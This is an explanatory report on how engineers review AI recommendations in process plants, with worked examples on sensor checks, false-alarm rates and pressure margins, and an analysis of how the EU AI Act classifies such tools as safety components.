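# Expert review of AI recommendations in industry: regulatory classification and liability

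## Industrial decision-support tools and the people who act on them

In factories, refineries, power stations and gas networks, thousands of sensors report temperatures, pressures, flows and vibration, and control systems hold the process near its targets. People in a control room or an engineering office choose those targets and decide when a machine has to stop for repair. A decision-support tool is software that helps with such decisions by using plant data to produce a prediction or a recommendation. A person then decides whether to act on it, and the tool does not control any equipment itself.

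Engineers have used statistical models to support decisions for many years. Most newer tools use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Some use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In expert review, a qualified person checks an AI output before anyone acts on it.

### What the tools produce and who receives it

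The outputs differ in how far ahead they look, and so in how long a person has to think about them.

A demand forecast estimates how much product or energy customers will want in the coming weeks or months, and it goes to the people who plan purchasing and production. Former employees of the German chemical company BASF, interviewed for the research behind IoT Analytics' *State of digital in process manufacturing*, said that a shared store of company data let BASF use AI widely and that the cost of demand forecasting fell by more than 90 percent. A production schedule uses the forecast to set which unit makes what, and when. The planner or shift supervisor who receives it can usually rearrange it before it takes effect.

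Maintenance planners and reliability engineers receive estimates of remaining equipment life, which give the time until a bearing, pump or generator is likely to need repair. In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which includes a worked example. (Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment.) The fictional tool in the example is meant to detect a generator failure 30 days in advance, so that the operations team can schedule the work and the maintenance crew can carry it out. The only risk the example lists is that a wrong prediction leads the company to replace equipment too early. It omits the risk that the tool misses a failure, which is more likely to hurt somebody.

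A set-point is the target value that a controller holds, such as the temperature at the top of a distillation column. Tools that recommend set-points usually serve the control-room operator, who watches and runs the process during a shift. In November 2026, the chemical company Evonik described one such tool, COMPAS, which is in use at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. The developers simulated more than a million operating scenarios, then trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. Operators see the most efficient operating point on a dashboard and decide whether to adopt it. In the first applications, the plants used about 6 percent less steam for the same output.

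Anomaly alerts leave much less time. They flag readings that depart from the normal pattern, often before any conventional alarm sounds, and go to the operator or to an engineer who watches a group of machines. Honeywell (2026) reported that, in pilots, a new control-room product predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes in advance. An operator with five minutes can check a few other instruments and perhaps call a colleague, whereas a reviewer with 30 days can order an inspection.

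The newest kind of output is an answer in ordinary language. Tan and Hoffmann (2026), who both work for the automation equipment seller ABB, describe assistants in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* that answer operators' questions and recommend ways of handling a situation in the plant. They also warn that an operator could ask how to run the process in an unsafe condition that looks more profitable, a misuse that older tools hardly allowed. *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, covers a demonstration of AVA, a commercial assistant from the software company AspenTech. A user asks why a crude oil unit is running below its target of 25,000 barrels a day. AVA takes a snapshot of the controller, simulates changes to one variable after another and ranks the results by how close each comes to the target. AspenTech ties the answers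 to simulation because, according to its AI chief Heiko Claussen, a language model alone would make up an explanation of the controller.

### Advisory and closed-loop mode

In advisory mode, a person must accept a recommendation before anything changes in the plant. In closed-loop mode, the equipment carries out the software's output automatically while people supervise.

Closed loops are an old technology. Examples include thermostats and advanced process control, which is software that adjusts many set-points together using a mathematical model of the unit. In the IoT Analytics survey of 120 senior people at process manufacturers (makers of bulk goods such as chemicals, fuels and metals), 78 percent had deployed advanced process control. Manufacturers therefore already know how the operator's job changes when software acts by itself. Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer, told Chemical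 Processing about two operators on the same type of unit. When a belt broke on a cooler, the first realised that the control software would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, so they adjusted the model by hand to hold the rate steady during the repair and had the unit back to normal within 20 minutes. In another incident, the second operator saw the feed fall and could say only that the software had done it.

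CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly distinguish "passive" from "active" AI. They suggest feeding recommendations from passive systems into the plant's existing change-management process, through which engineers propose and approve alterations. They urge caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they advise owners to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop.

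Where the software runs also matters. Some of it is part of the machine. Certain modern controllers run small pre-trained models, and Tan and Hoffmann describe collaborative robots that slow down when their software detects a likely collision with a person. Other software runs separately, on a server or in a supplier's cloud. The American company Augury, for instance, sells sensors that clip on to a machine and send vibration, temperature and magnetic-field data away for analysis. Location does not determine whether software acts or only advises. A smart sensor inside a pump, for example, may only raise an alert, while a program hundreds of kilometres away can run a cooling plant. Lawyers consider both the software's location and whether it acts or advises when they ask whether a tool is a safety component.

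### From advice to automatic control in Google's data centres

The best-documented case of a tool moving from advisory to closed-loop mode is some years old and comes from data centres, whose cooling plant of pumps, chillers and towers resembles that of many factories.

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first stage of a project in which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on historical readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the team could check whether a recommended action would push the site outside its limits. Operators vetted the recommended actions and carried them out. In a test at a working data centre,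 cooling energy use fell by 40 percent while the recommendations were on.

The operators learned from the tool, for example, that spreading the cooling load over more equipment saved energy. But they found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the automated system that followed. Every five minutes, the cloud software took a snapshot of the cooling system, predicted the effects of possible actions, discarded those in which it had low confidence and sent the best remaining ones to the site. The local control system there checked them against its own limits and put them into effect. This amounted to 288 rounds of decisions a day, far more than anyone could review one by one.

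Operators now exercised their judgement earlier, by writing the safety constraints that every action had to satisfy. They could also leave AI control at any time and return to the older rules. The engineers confined the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. Average savings were about 30 percent, up from 12 percent at launch nine months earlier. The company's own figures for 2016 and 2018 do not show that automatic control saved less than advice had, because the first comes from a test at one site and the second is an average against a historical baseline.

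### Closed-loop AI in process plants in 2025 and 2026

This is harder to try in a chemical plant or gas works, where a wrong action can release flammable or toxic substances, but some companies have done it.

In October 2025 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). This step uses a chemical called an amine to strip corrosive gases out of natural gas. The agents used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and around 5 percent less power. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

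Honeywell has worked with the petrochemical company Borouge at Ruwais, in Abu Dhabi. Borouge announced a completed proof of concept in January 2026, after trials in 2025, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). In June, Honeywell introduced the resulting product, Experion Cognition, for sale from the third quarter. It makes both recommendations and automated decisions in the same control room, so the distinction between advice and automation can fall within a single product. The Fadhili and Ruwais accounts both come from companies with an interest in promoting their systems or projects, and neither includes a count of wrong actions or operator interventions.

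Surveys suggest that such plants are still a minority. IoT Analytics found that 38 percent of process manufacturers were exploring AI optimisation but judged deployment to be low. In the manufacturing survey behind Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing*, 42 percent reported using machine learning and 18 percent reported using "physical AI" or closed-loop systems, a category that mixes robots with process control. Energy companies may be moving faster. S&P Global found that they were investing more quickly than other industries in uses that need little or no human intervention, though only 43 percent of their recent AI projects were forecast to pay off within a year of launch.

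The research literature is even more cautious, at least about reinforcement learning. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that methods that succeed in simulation have persistently lagged in industrial use, perhaps because many of the algorithms need so much trial data. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) finds very few studies of real deployments. Closed-loop AI is in use on some working process units, but a person who reviews AI output in 2026 is more likely to use a dashboard like Evonik's than to work in an autonomous control room.

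IoT Analytics advises manufacturers with old equipment to start with decision support, then move to process optimisers and eventually to autonomous agents. A company that follows this advice will at some point remove a reviewer's approval step that it once relied on, which can have legal as well as technical consequences.

### Providers, plant companies and the people in the plant

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its authority, which here usually means the company that runs the plant. A manufacturer that builds a tool for its own plants and puts it into service under its own name fits both definitions.

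The Act also uses "operator" as an umbrella term for providers, deployers, importers and several others. In a plant, the operator is the person in the control room, so anyone reading the law alongside a site procedure has to distinguish the two meanings.

The reviewing engineer is often a different person from the operator, such as a specialist in rotating machines who works days in an office and sees the operator's screens only on request. Neither is likely to be an expert in AI. Tan and Hoffmann observe that operators and maintenance technicians will switch a system off the first time it produces a false result they cannot explain. Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, told Chemical Processing that an operator is "obligated to turn it off" in that situation, because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running.

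### Classification and liability

The law classifies these tools before they are used and decides who pays after an accident. Classification under the EU AI Act depends heavily on a tool's intended purpose, as the provider specifies it in instructions, technical documents and sales material. A high-risk classification brings duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight. Under *Recital 9*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, existing rights to compensation "remain unaffected and fully applicable". So a tool outside the high-risk class can still prove defective and leave its maker owing damages, and a provider that has met every duty for a high-risk tool can still face a claim. The legal tests also differ. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, explains in Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* that under the EU's updated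 product-liability rules an injured person need only show that the product was defective and caused harm, and does not have to prove negligence. Those rules protect individuals and their property and do not help companies to sue, so a plant company with a wrecked machine has to seek compensation another way, starting with its supply contract.

### An example: the compressor at a gas storage site

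Suppose a company in the EU stores natural gas underground, using a large compressor to push the gas into the store. The site, companies and figures in this example are invented. Sensors on the compressor's bearings measure vibration and send the readings to a cloud tool that an outside supplier developed and sells under its own name. The supplier is therefore the provider, and the storage company is the deployer. The supplier's manual describes the tool as an aid to efficient running and maintenance planning.

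The tool recommends a load for the compressor and a date for its next maintenance, but it has no connection to the controls. A separate device shuts the compressor down if vibration passes a fixed limit, whatever the tool has recommended. Engineers call such an independent safeguard a protection layer.

One Monday the tool recommends cutting the compressor's load from 90 to 70 percent and doing its maintenance in three weeks instead of twelve. The recommendation goes to the site's reliability engineer. If the engineer accepts it, the control-room operator lowers the load, a planner books the crew, and the company injects less gas that month. If the engineer rejects it, the compressor stays at 90 percent and the maintenance date doesn't change.

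## What an expert must check before acting on an output

A model can predict a plant's behaviour accurately and still recommend the wrong settings. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, showed this on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, a raw material for glues and paints. Because the plant was simulated, they knew its single most profitable operating point. They trained six versions of a model on the plant's data, with twenty copies of each. All six passed the checks an engineer would normally run, since they predicted unseen data well and the copies agreed with each other.

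Only one version of the model reliably found the right operating point, and it was trained on direct measurements of reaction rates, which real plants rarely have. In the worst cases, following the other versions would have cost about 30 percent of the profit when the model included known physics and more than 50 percent when it did not. These versions matched the concentrations leaving the reactor but misjudged the underlying reaction rates, on which the best settings depend. The data were good enough, since a conventional model with the right form of rate equation, fitted to a small fraction of the same data, came within 1.3 percent of the best profit.

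A good accuracy score is therefore little help in deciding whether to follow a recommendation. The checks below are in the order an engineer would make them, because there is no point in debating a tool's objective if its sensor is loose.

### Sensor data

*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the systems that monitor rotating machines in process plants miss few faults, but that fewer than 20 percent of their alarms are informative. The analysts interviewed for the paper, at two large process companies in northern Sweden and an equipment supplier, wanted fewer false alarms, especially those from faulty cables and sensors.

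At the hypothetical gas storage site, the tool recommended a lower load because the vibration reading had risen at one compressor bearing. A loose cable can cause the same jump. The reliability engineer can compare the neighbouring bearing, look at the oil temperature and send someone out with a handheld vibration meter. A badly worn bearing tends to run hot or sound rough, while a loose cable disturbs only its own signal. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to train staff in this kind of cross-check, and they count human senses among the alternative sensors.

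### The plant's present state

Next, the engineer checks whether the model's training data cover the way the plant is running today. Tan and Hoffmann explain why the data often do not. Industrial data are mostly streams of uneventful readings, whereas consumer data are plentiful and usually come with context, such as photo captions. Two machines of the same build may also do such different jobs that developers cannot simply pool their records. The training data for a tool built for one compressor may include no failures of that compressor.

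Records also become outdated. Tan and Hoffmann point out that companies overhaul their plants every few years without updating the engineering data. They give this as a reason to learn from measurements instead of building detailed physical models, but measurements taken before an overhaul are outdated too. If the storage company fitted a new impeller last summer, the compressor's normal vibration has changed, and the tool may report the new pattern as a developing fault or miss a real fault that resembles the old pattern. The engineer needs to know when the training data end, what has changed since then, and what range of loads and pressures the data cover.

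Staying inside that range is necessary but not sufficient, because Dake and colleagues tested their models entirely within it. Regular recalibration is not sufficient either. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026) notes that updating a model's parameters does not guarantee that it will find the plant's best operating point if the model's structure differs from the plant's.

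### Constraints missing from the objective

An optimiser, software that searches for the best settings, accounts only for the goals its developers specified. Suppose the compressor tool's goals are to extend bearing life and save electricity, and cutting the load from 90 to 70 percent does both. A centrifugal compressor that moves too little gas against a high pressure can go into surge, in which the flow repeatedly reverses and shakes the machine. The pressure in the store rises as it fills, so a load that was safe in May may be too low in September. If the tool's model has no surge limit, it can recommend that load in both months without making an arithmetic error.

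The missing constraint may also be legal or commercial, such as an emissions permit or a contract to inject a certain volume of gas by October. The reviewer has to learn of these limits from a source other than the tool.

### Correlation and intervention

Plant data are a poor guide to causes because automatic controllers are always adjusting the process. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (2026) models a vessel whose temperature affects product quality. A controller holds the temperature steady by moving a coolant valve. The better the controller works, the less the temperature varies and the harder it is to see the temperature's effect on quality. Disturbances show up in the valve's movements instead.

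A tool trained on a plant's operating records might find that poor batches coincide with a wide-open coolant valve and recommend closing it. The valve was open because the reaction was running hot, so closing it would remove the cooling when the vessel most needed it. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Industrial Automation* (2026) reports the same problem at a working heat-supply facility. The researchers found strong correlations among the facility's signals but warned that the readings came from feedback loops, because controllers held the hot-water temperature and the pressure difference.

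Before changing a setting on an AI's recommendation, the engineer should look for evidence that the setting causes the predicted effect. This could be a physical mechanism or the recorded result of an earlier, deliberate change to the setting. A correlation can be enough to justify an inspection. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on data for 10,000 machine tools. The best correlation-based model cut failure costs by 70.8 percent and a causal model by 66.4 percent, though the causal model was better at identifying why a machine would fail.

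### Whether the action can be undone

A correct diagnosis can still lead to a bad action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating language models' advice in industrial plants, gives the example of a reactor that has lost its cooling. A model may identify the fault and then recommend a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow meter, exceeds its authority or comes too late. The framework checks the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, whether the action is authorised and reversible, and its physical consequences. Advice that fails any of these checks is ineligible, however useful it looks. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper answers when the evidence is weak. The work published so far includes the method and two plant profiles, but no scores for particular models.

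The compressor recommendation is to lower the load and change the maintenance date, and the load is easier to reverse. The operator can restore it within minutes, losing only a little gas. Once a crew has opened the casing, the machine is out of service and the money is spent. A sensible engineer might accept the lower load at once, provided it stays clear of surge, and keep the existing maintenance date until a second measurement is available.

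### How many alerts are real

Suppose a company monitors 500 machines, of which 1 percent are about to fail. Its tool detects 90 percent of failing machines and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of healthy ones. On average, it flags 4.5 of the 5 failing machines and about 25 of the 495 healthy ones. An alert therefore has about a 15 percent chance of being real (4.5 out of about 29). This is much lower than most people expect from a tool that detects 90 percent of failures, because there are 99 healthy machines for every failing one.

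Now an inspector checks each flagged machine with a handheld meter. The meter has the same error rates as the tool, and its errors are independent of the tool's. The table gives illustrative average counts.

| Situation | Failing machines | Healthy machines | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alert | 5 | 495 | 1% |
| The tool raises an alert | 4.5 | 24.75 | 15% |
| The meter confirms the alert | 4.05 | 1.24 | 77% |
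| The meter reads normal | 0.45 | 23.5 | 2% |

One independent measurement raises the chance from 15 to 77 percent. A second program that reads the same sensor through the same bad cable is not independent, so its agreement with the first leaves the chance at 15 percent.

A 15 percent chance of failure can still justify a visit. In the data that Dhande and colleagues used, a missed failure cost about fifty times as much as a false alarm, so following up an alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above about 2 percent. However, about 25 of every 29 visits find nothing. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists waste, downtime and alarm fatigue (loss of trust in the system) among the results of frequent false positives.

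Suppliers often quote precision, the share of alerts that proved real in a test, which depends heavily on how common failures were in that test. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which concerns software agents, reports precision of 97 to 99 percent on a set of runs where 87 percent had failed. It also states that most alerts would be false alarms at realistic failure rates. A plant company should ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then use them to recalculate precision at its own failure rate.

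### An optimiser close to a pressure limit

In another example with illustrative figures, an optimiser sets the pressure in a vessel with an operating limit of 100 bar. Higher pressure earns more money. The model's predictions are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 bar.

If the optimiser may go up to the 100-bar limit, it will choose settings with a predicted pressure of exactly 100 bar. The true pressure will then exceed the limit half the time, even though the model is accurate to about 1 percent. A margin of 1 bar reduces the chance of a breach to 16 percent, 2 bar to 2.3 percent and 3 bar to 0.13 percent. With a new setting every day and independent errors, the chance of at least one breach in a month is still 50 percent with the 2-bar margin and about 4 percent with the 3-bar margin.

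Control engineers use the term back-off for the margin between the limits in a model and the plant's true limits. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes how to tighten the model's limits so that the real plant stays within its true ones. Too large a margin costs money. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) gives an example from antibody production in which the margin prevented every breach but kept the process far from its most profitable point.

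The reviewer should find out where the 1-bar figure came from. Operators usually keep pressure well below the limit, so the figure may be based on the model's errors at 80 or 90 bar and be too small at 100. If the model reads 1 bar low near the limit, an apparent 3-bar margin is really 2 bar. The relief valve should still prevent an accident, but it is the plant's last safeguard and should not be relied on every month to control pressure.

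### Language-model assistants

Errors in a language model's output are harder to spot because its wrong answers read as well as its right ones. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe an assistant that GE Vernova installed at two gas power plants to help engineers trace the causes of shutdowns. In an early prototype, an AI model that reads images processed a 6,979-page printout of the control logic. Its output for single pages looked plausible, but only about half the connections it reported across the whole document were correct. Many pages were not diagrams, labels did not always match the names inside the controller, and the model could not follow a connection from one page to the next.

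The team then learned from controls engineers that the design software could export the same connections as a structured file, which loaded in under ten seconds. In the current version, conventional software retrieves the connections, and the language model only interprets the question and explains the result. The assistant declines questions it cannot handle and asks the user to choose when a name matches several components. Fu and Gabriel caution that the written explanation can still contain errors, so a reviewer should also read the retrieved connections. These show only the possible causes of a shutdown, so the reviewer needs measurements from that day to identify the actual cause.

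The unsafe but profitable operation that Tan and Hoffmann warn about is harder to catch, because every fact in the answer may be true. Suppose an operator asks how to get more product from a reactor, and the assistant suggests a temperature above the ceiling in the site's procedure. The yield may well rise, and similar reactors elsewhere may run at that temperature, but they may have larger coolers. The advice comes from the model's general knowledge of such processes. A reviewer who checks only the yield calculation will approve it, and needs the operating procedure to see that the temperature is too high.

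CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, since they can fabricate plausible information. But in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o quoted readings accurately and proposed moving a control rod in 5 percent steps with 30-second pauses. Quoting readings accurately doesn't show that the assistant can choose a safe action, though the pauses would at least give an operator time to stop.

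### Sleipner A, 1991

The loss of the Sleipner A platform involved conventional engineering software, not AI. On 23 August 1991, a wall in the platform's concrete base cracked during a submersion test in a Norwegian fjord. The pumps could not keep up with the water, and the structure sank within 18 minutes of the first bang. Nobody was hurt. SINTEF, the research organisation that advised the investigation, put the total loss at about $700 million.

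The base consisted of 24 large cells. Small triangular spaces between them, called tricells, filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand its pressure. The designers used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces on each. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), the model had 23,000 elements, and in the area that failed it gave shear forces at only 53 percent of their correct values. (Shear is the force that tends to slide one part of a wall past another.)

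The designers also overestimated the wall's strength. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, report that the building-code formula predicted the wall would fail under 120 metres of water, but it broke at about 65. Statoil, the platform's owner, found that the design would have been unsound even with the correct forces, because the designers never did the separate, detailed analysis that the joint between the walls needed.

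People reviewed the results. The software examined several thousand locations under several hundred load combinations and picked out the critical ones, which engineers could check by hand. Both errors made the ends of the tricell walls look safe, so the software never picked them out. The company's expensive and formal quality assurance also missed the problem.

After the accident, Collins and colleagues ran a more realistic analysis, and its first result predicted failure at 62 metres. According to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the builder confirmed the cause by testing eight full-scale sections. A much simpler hand calculation would have found the shear error. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) shows that this calculation gives the exact shear, because water presses evenly on the wall and each end carries half the load. Engineers designed the replacement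 by hand, with methods from the slide-rule era, and had built most of it before the new computer results arrived.

A reviewer who looks only at a tool's alerts repeats the Sleipner engineers' mistake. In the 500-machine example, the tool misses one failing machine in ten. That machine is among the 470 or so without an alert, so the reviewer can find it only by inspecting some of those machines.

### When a review adds only delay or error

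Some tools do better than the people who check them. No analyst can examine every vibration recording from a large plant, and Google's cooling software found ways to save energy that its operators had not been using. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system that predicts failures among more than 10,000 graphics processors. Engineers confirmed 40 of the 50 alerts it raised in one month. Its developers had set the threshold to keep false alarms rare and do not disclose how many failures it missed. In *Triplet Feature Fusion for Equipment Anomaly Prediction* (2026), a model detected 92.6 percent of equipment anomalies 30 days ahead and raised 6 false alarms on 7,961 normal samples.

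With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, close to that result, the 500-machine company would get about 4.6 true alerts and half a false one, so roughly 90 percent of alerts would be real. If a reviewer then dismissed alerts with the same error rates as the handheld meter, the review would, on average, prevent half a needless inspection and discard 0.46 real warnings. If a missed failure costs fifty times as much as a false alarm, those discarded warnings would cost as much as about 23 needless inspections, far more than the half an inspection saved.

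Even with the original tool and its 25 false alarms, the review has only a slight net benefit. It avoids 23.5 needless inspections but loses 0.45 real warnings, which are worth 22.5 inspections. At these costs, a doubtful second reading is better used to decide which machine to inspect first than to cancel an inspection. The result would be different if each inspection meant shutting down a production line.

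A plausible recovery action can also be unsafe if it comes too late, as *From Detection to Action* (2026) points out. When an alert gives five minutes' warning and the recommended step is inexpensive, familiar and easy to undo, the operator should usually take it first and investigate afterwards. The compressor's automatic shutdown should not wait for human review.

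## Classifying a tool under the EU AI Act by its purpose and the effects of its failure

The provider of an AI tool has to decide whether the tool is high-risk before selling it or putting it into service, and so before any engineer has accepted or rejected its recommendations. The classification depends on what the provider built the tool to do and what could happen when it fails, and accuracy plays little part. A monitoring tool that misses one failing bearing in ten can therefore belong to the same class as one that misses one in a hundred.

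The EU AI Act classifies AI tools as high-risk by two routes. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, though Article 6(3) exempts some tools with those uses. Article 6(1), the product-safety route, covers AI for products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances and equipment for explosive atmospheres. A tool that is not high-risk under one route can still be high-risk under the other.

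### The 2026 amendment and the draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, with worked examples for providers and inspectors. Seven weeks later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, including its definition of a safety component. The amendment took effect on 27 July.

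The draft therefore quotes the old definition, but it takes the planned changes into account, according to the Commission's consultation text, which the software industry group BSA has posted. One sentence about safety functions is almost identical in the draft and in the preamble to the amending regulation.

The consultation closed on 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance software vendor's guide, the Commission promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. It had apparently not done so by early December. Both the draft and the final version are only guidance, and the general part of the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), leaves the final interpretation to the EU Court of Justice. Inspectors will still start from the Commission's reading, as Secure Privacy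 points out, so a provider that departs from it needs written reasons. Where the draft and the amended Act differ, the Act prevails.

### The procedure

A provider can work through the product-safety route in four steps.

1. Write down the tool's intended purpose, using the instructions, the technical documents and the sales material.
2. Decide whether that purpose is to protect people or property by preventing harm or limiting it. If it is, the tool has a safety function and is a safety component.
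3. If it is not, work out whether a failure of the tool would endanger health and safety. If it would, the tool is a safety component anyway.
4. Identify the product that the tool belongs to. Check whether one of the laws in Annex I of the Act covers that product and requires a third-party conformity assessment.

A conformity assessment is the procedure a manufacturer uses to show that a product meets the legal requirements. A third-party assessment involves an independent organisation called a notified body. A safety component is high-risk under this route only if the product it belongs to needs a third-party assessment. Some software is itself a regulated product, and its classification under this route then depends only on the product law and the assessment.

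In paragraph 22 of the draft, the European Commission applies the route equally whether the tool is inside the machine or supplied as a software update, an add-on or a remote service. A supplier therefore cannot take a vibration model out of the high-risk class by moving it from the compressor's controller to a cloud server.

It is less clear when a separately sold tool is part of a product. The Commission includes tools that the supplier also sells on their own, if they are meant to be part of a regulated product. But a supplier might offer one cloud service for compressors, pumps and fans of every make, years after those machines left the factory. In their response to the consultation, DIHK's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the German chambers of commerce asked for examples of add-ons and cloud services that become part of a product after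 its sale.

### Intended purpose

The tool's classification depends partly on its sales material. If the brochure promises fewer accidents, a manual that limits the tool to maintenance planning does not settle the classification.

According to DIHK's summary of paragraph 12 of the draft, the Commission would also treat a tool as intended for high-risk uses if its documents present it as suitable for many contexts and do not consistently restrict its use. This applies especially if the high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. DIHK objects that the passage blurs the line between the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose. The criticism is fair, but a provider still has to plan for the passage staying in the final version.

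Suppliers of language-model assistants are the most exposed, because their products will answer almost any question about a plant. A supplier that does not want operators to ask its assistant whether a reactor is safe to restart should rule out that use in its manual, contract and brochure.

### Safety functions, and tools used "solely" for other purposes

The 2026 regulation added a sentence to Article 3(14) of the Act under which a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to keep people or property safe by preventing or reducing risks. The European Commission's AI Act help pages list systems that take action, such as one that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown, and systems that only monitor, such as one that detects abnormal behaviour that may lead to harm. A tool can therefore have a safety function without controlling any equipment.

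The new Article 6(1a) excludes from the definition tools "solely used" for the non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Most of the tools that plants use for forecasts, schedules and set-points fit that list, so many providers will want to rely on the exclusion. The word "solely" limits how far they can do so.

If the compressor tool's supplier sells it for efficiency, but the storage company's engineers start using its vibration trend to decide whether people may enter the compressor hall, the tool would no longer be solely used for non-safety purposes on the wording of Article 6(1a). Recital 7, in the preamble to the amending regulation, instead refers to systems "intended to solely fulfil" such functions. On that wording, the tool would keep its exemption because the supplier's intention decides.

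The recital suits a system in which the provider classifies the tool before anyone has used it. But a recital cannot override an article, and the Court of Justice has not yet chosen between the two. A provider can protect itself by stating in its documents that the tool must not be used for safety purposes.

If a tool loses this exemption, the provider has to apply the ordinary definition in Article 3(14) to determine whether it is a safety component. If a plant company gives a tool a new purpose that makes it high-risk, the plant company counts as the provider under Article 25. The original supplier normally has to help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its tool was not to be changed into a high-risk system. Article 25 does not apply to AI for machinery, which the 2026 regulation moved into a separate regime.

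### When failure would endanger health and safety

Article 6(1b) limits the exemption. Even a tool used only for optimisation is a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety".

The European Commission interprets failure broadly, to include missed faults, false alarms, outages, gradual drift and answers that arrive too late. Endangerment means an increase in hazard, for example when a product enters an unsafe state or stays in one. Purely financial loss, such as the cost of steam wasted because of a poor set-point, does not count as endangerment.

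The danger has to be more than a theoretical possibility, but the draft and the Act set slightly different thresholds. The draft includes systems whose failure "could" endanger someone, while Article 6(1b) uses "would", which suggests a closer link between the error and the danger. DIHK, writing about infrastructure, wants the Commission to require direct and foreseeable harm and to take account of backups and independent safety layers. The draft's chapter on products does not mention such safeguards, which is a serious omission for process plants, where engineers design on the assumption that any single device can fail and that another will catch the error.

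### The missing word "property"

The definition in Article 3(14) covers danger to persons or property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. For example, a tool that only optimises the speed of a water pump in a locked, unstaffed building could at worst wreck the pump, without hurting anyone. Under the definition alone, the tool is a safety component because its failure endangers property. Article 6(1a) excludes it because the plant company uses it solely for optimisation. Article 6(1b) does not reverse that exclusion, because the failure would not endanger anyone's health or safety.

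On the literal reading, an optimisation tool that endangers only property is outside the high-risk class. A lawyer could object that a tool that can wreck a pump is never "non-safety related", because the law treats damage to property as a safety matter. But the same argument would exclude every tool that can injure people from the exemption, leaving Article 6(1b) with no effect. Courts tend to avoid readings that make a provision pointless, so the literal reading looks stronger.

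The preamble doesn't explain why Article 6(1b) omits property. During the negotiations, VDMA, the German machinery industry's association, proposed a definition of safety component that covered only persons. Parliament and Council kept property in the definition, so they may have omitted it from the article as a partial concession or by oversight.

### The combustion optimiser and the heating scheduler

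Two examples in the European Commission's draft show how the tests work together. Both are household software designed to save energy. One adjusts the combustion in a gas appliance, and the other learns when the family is at home and schedules the heating accordingly.

Neither the combustion software nor the scheduler has a safety function, because the purpose of both is efficiency. A brochure could describe them in the same words, but their failures have different effects. If the appliance's design allows a fault in the combustion software to cause carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire, the software is a safety component. Under the amended Act, Article 6(1b) makes it one despite the exemption for optimisation. A fault in the scheduler leads to a cold house or a higher bill, so the scheduler is not a safety component.

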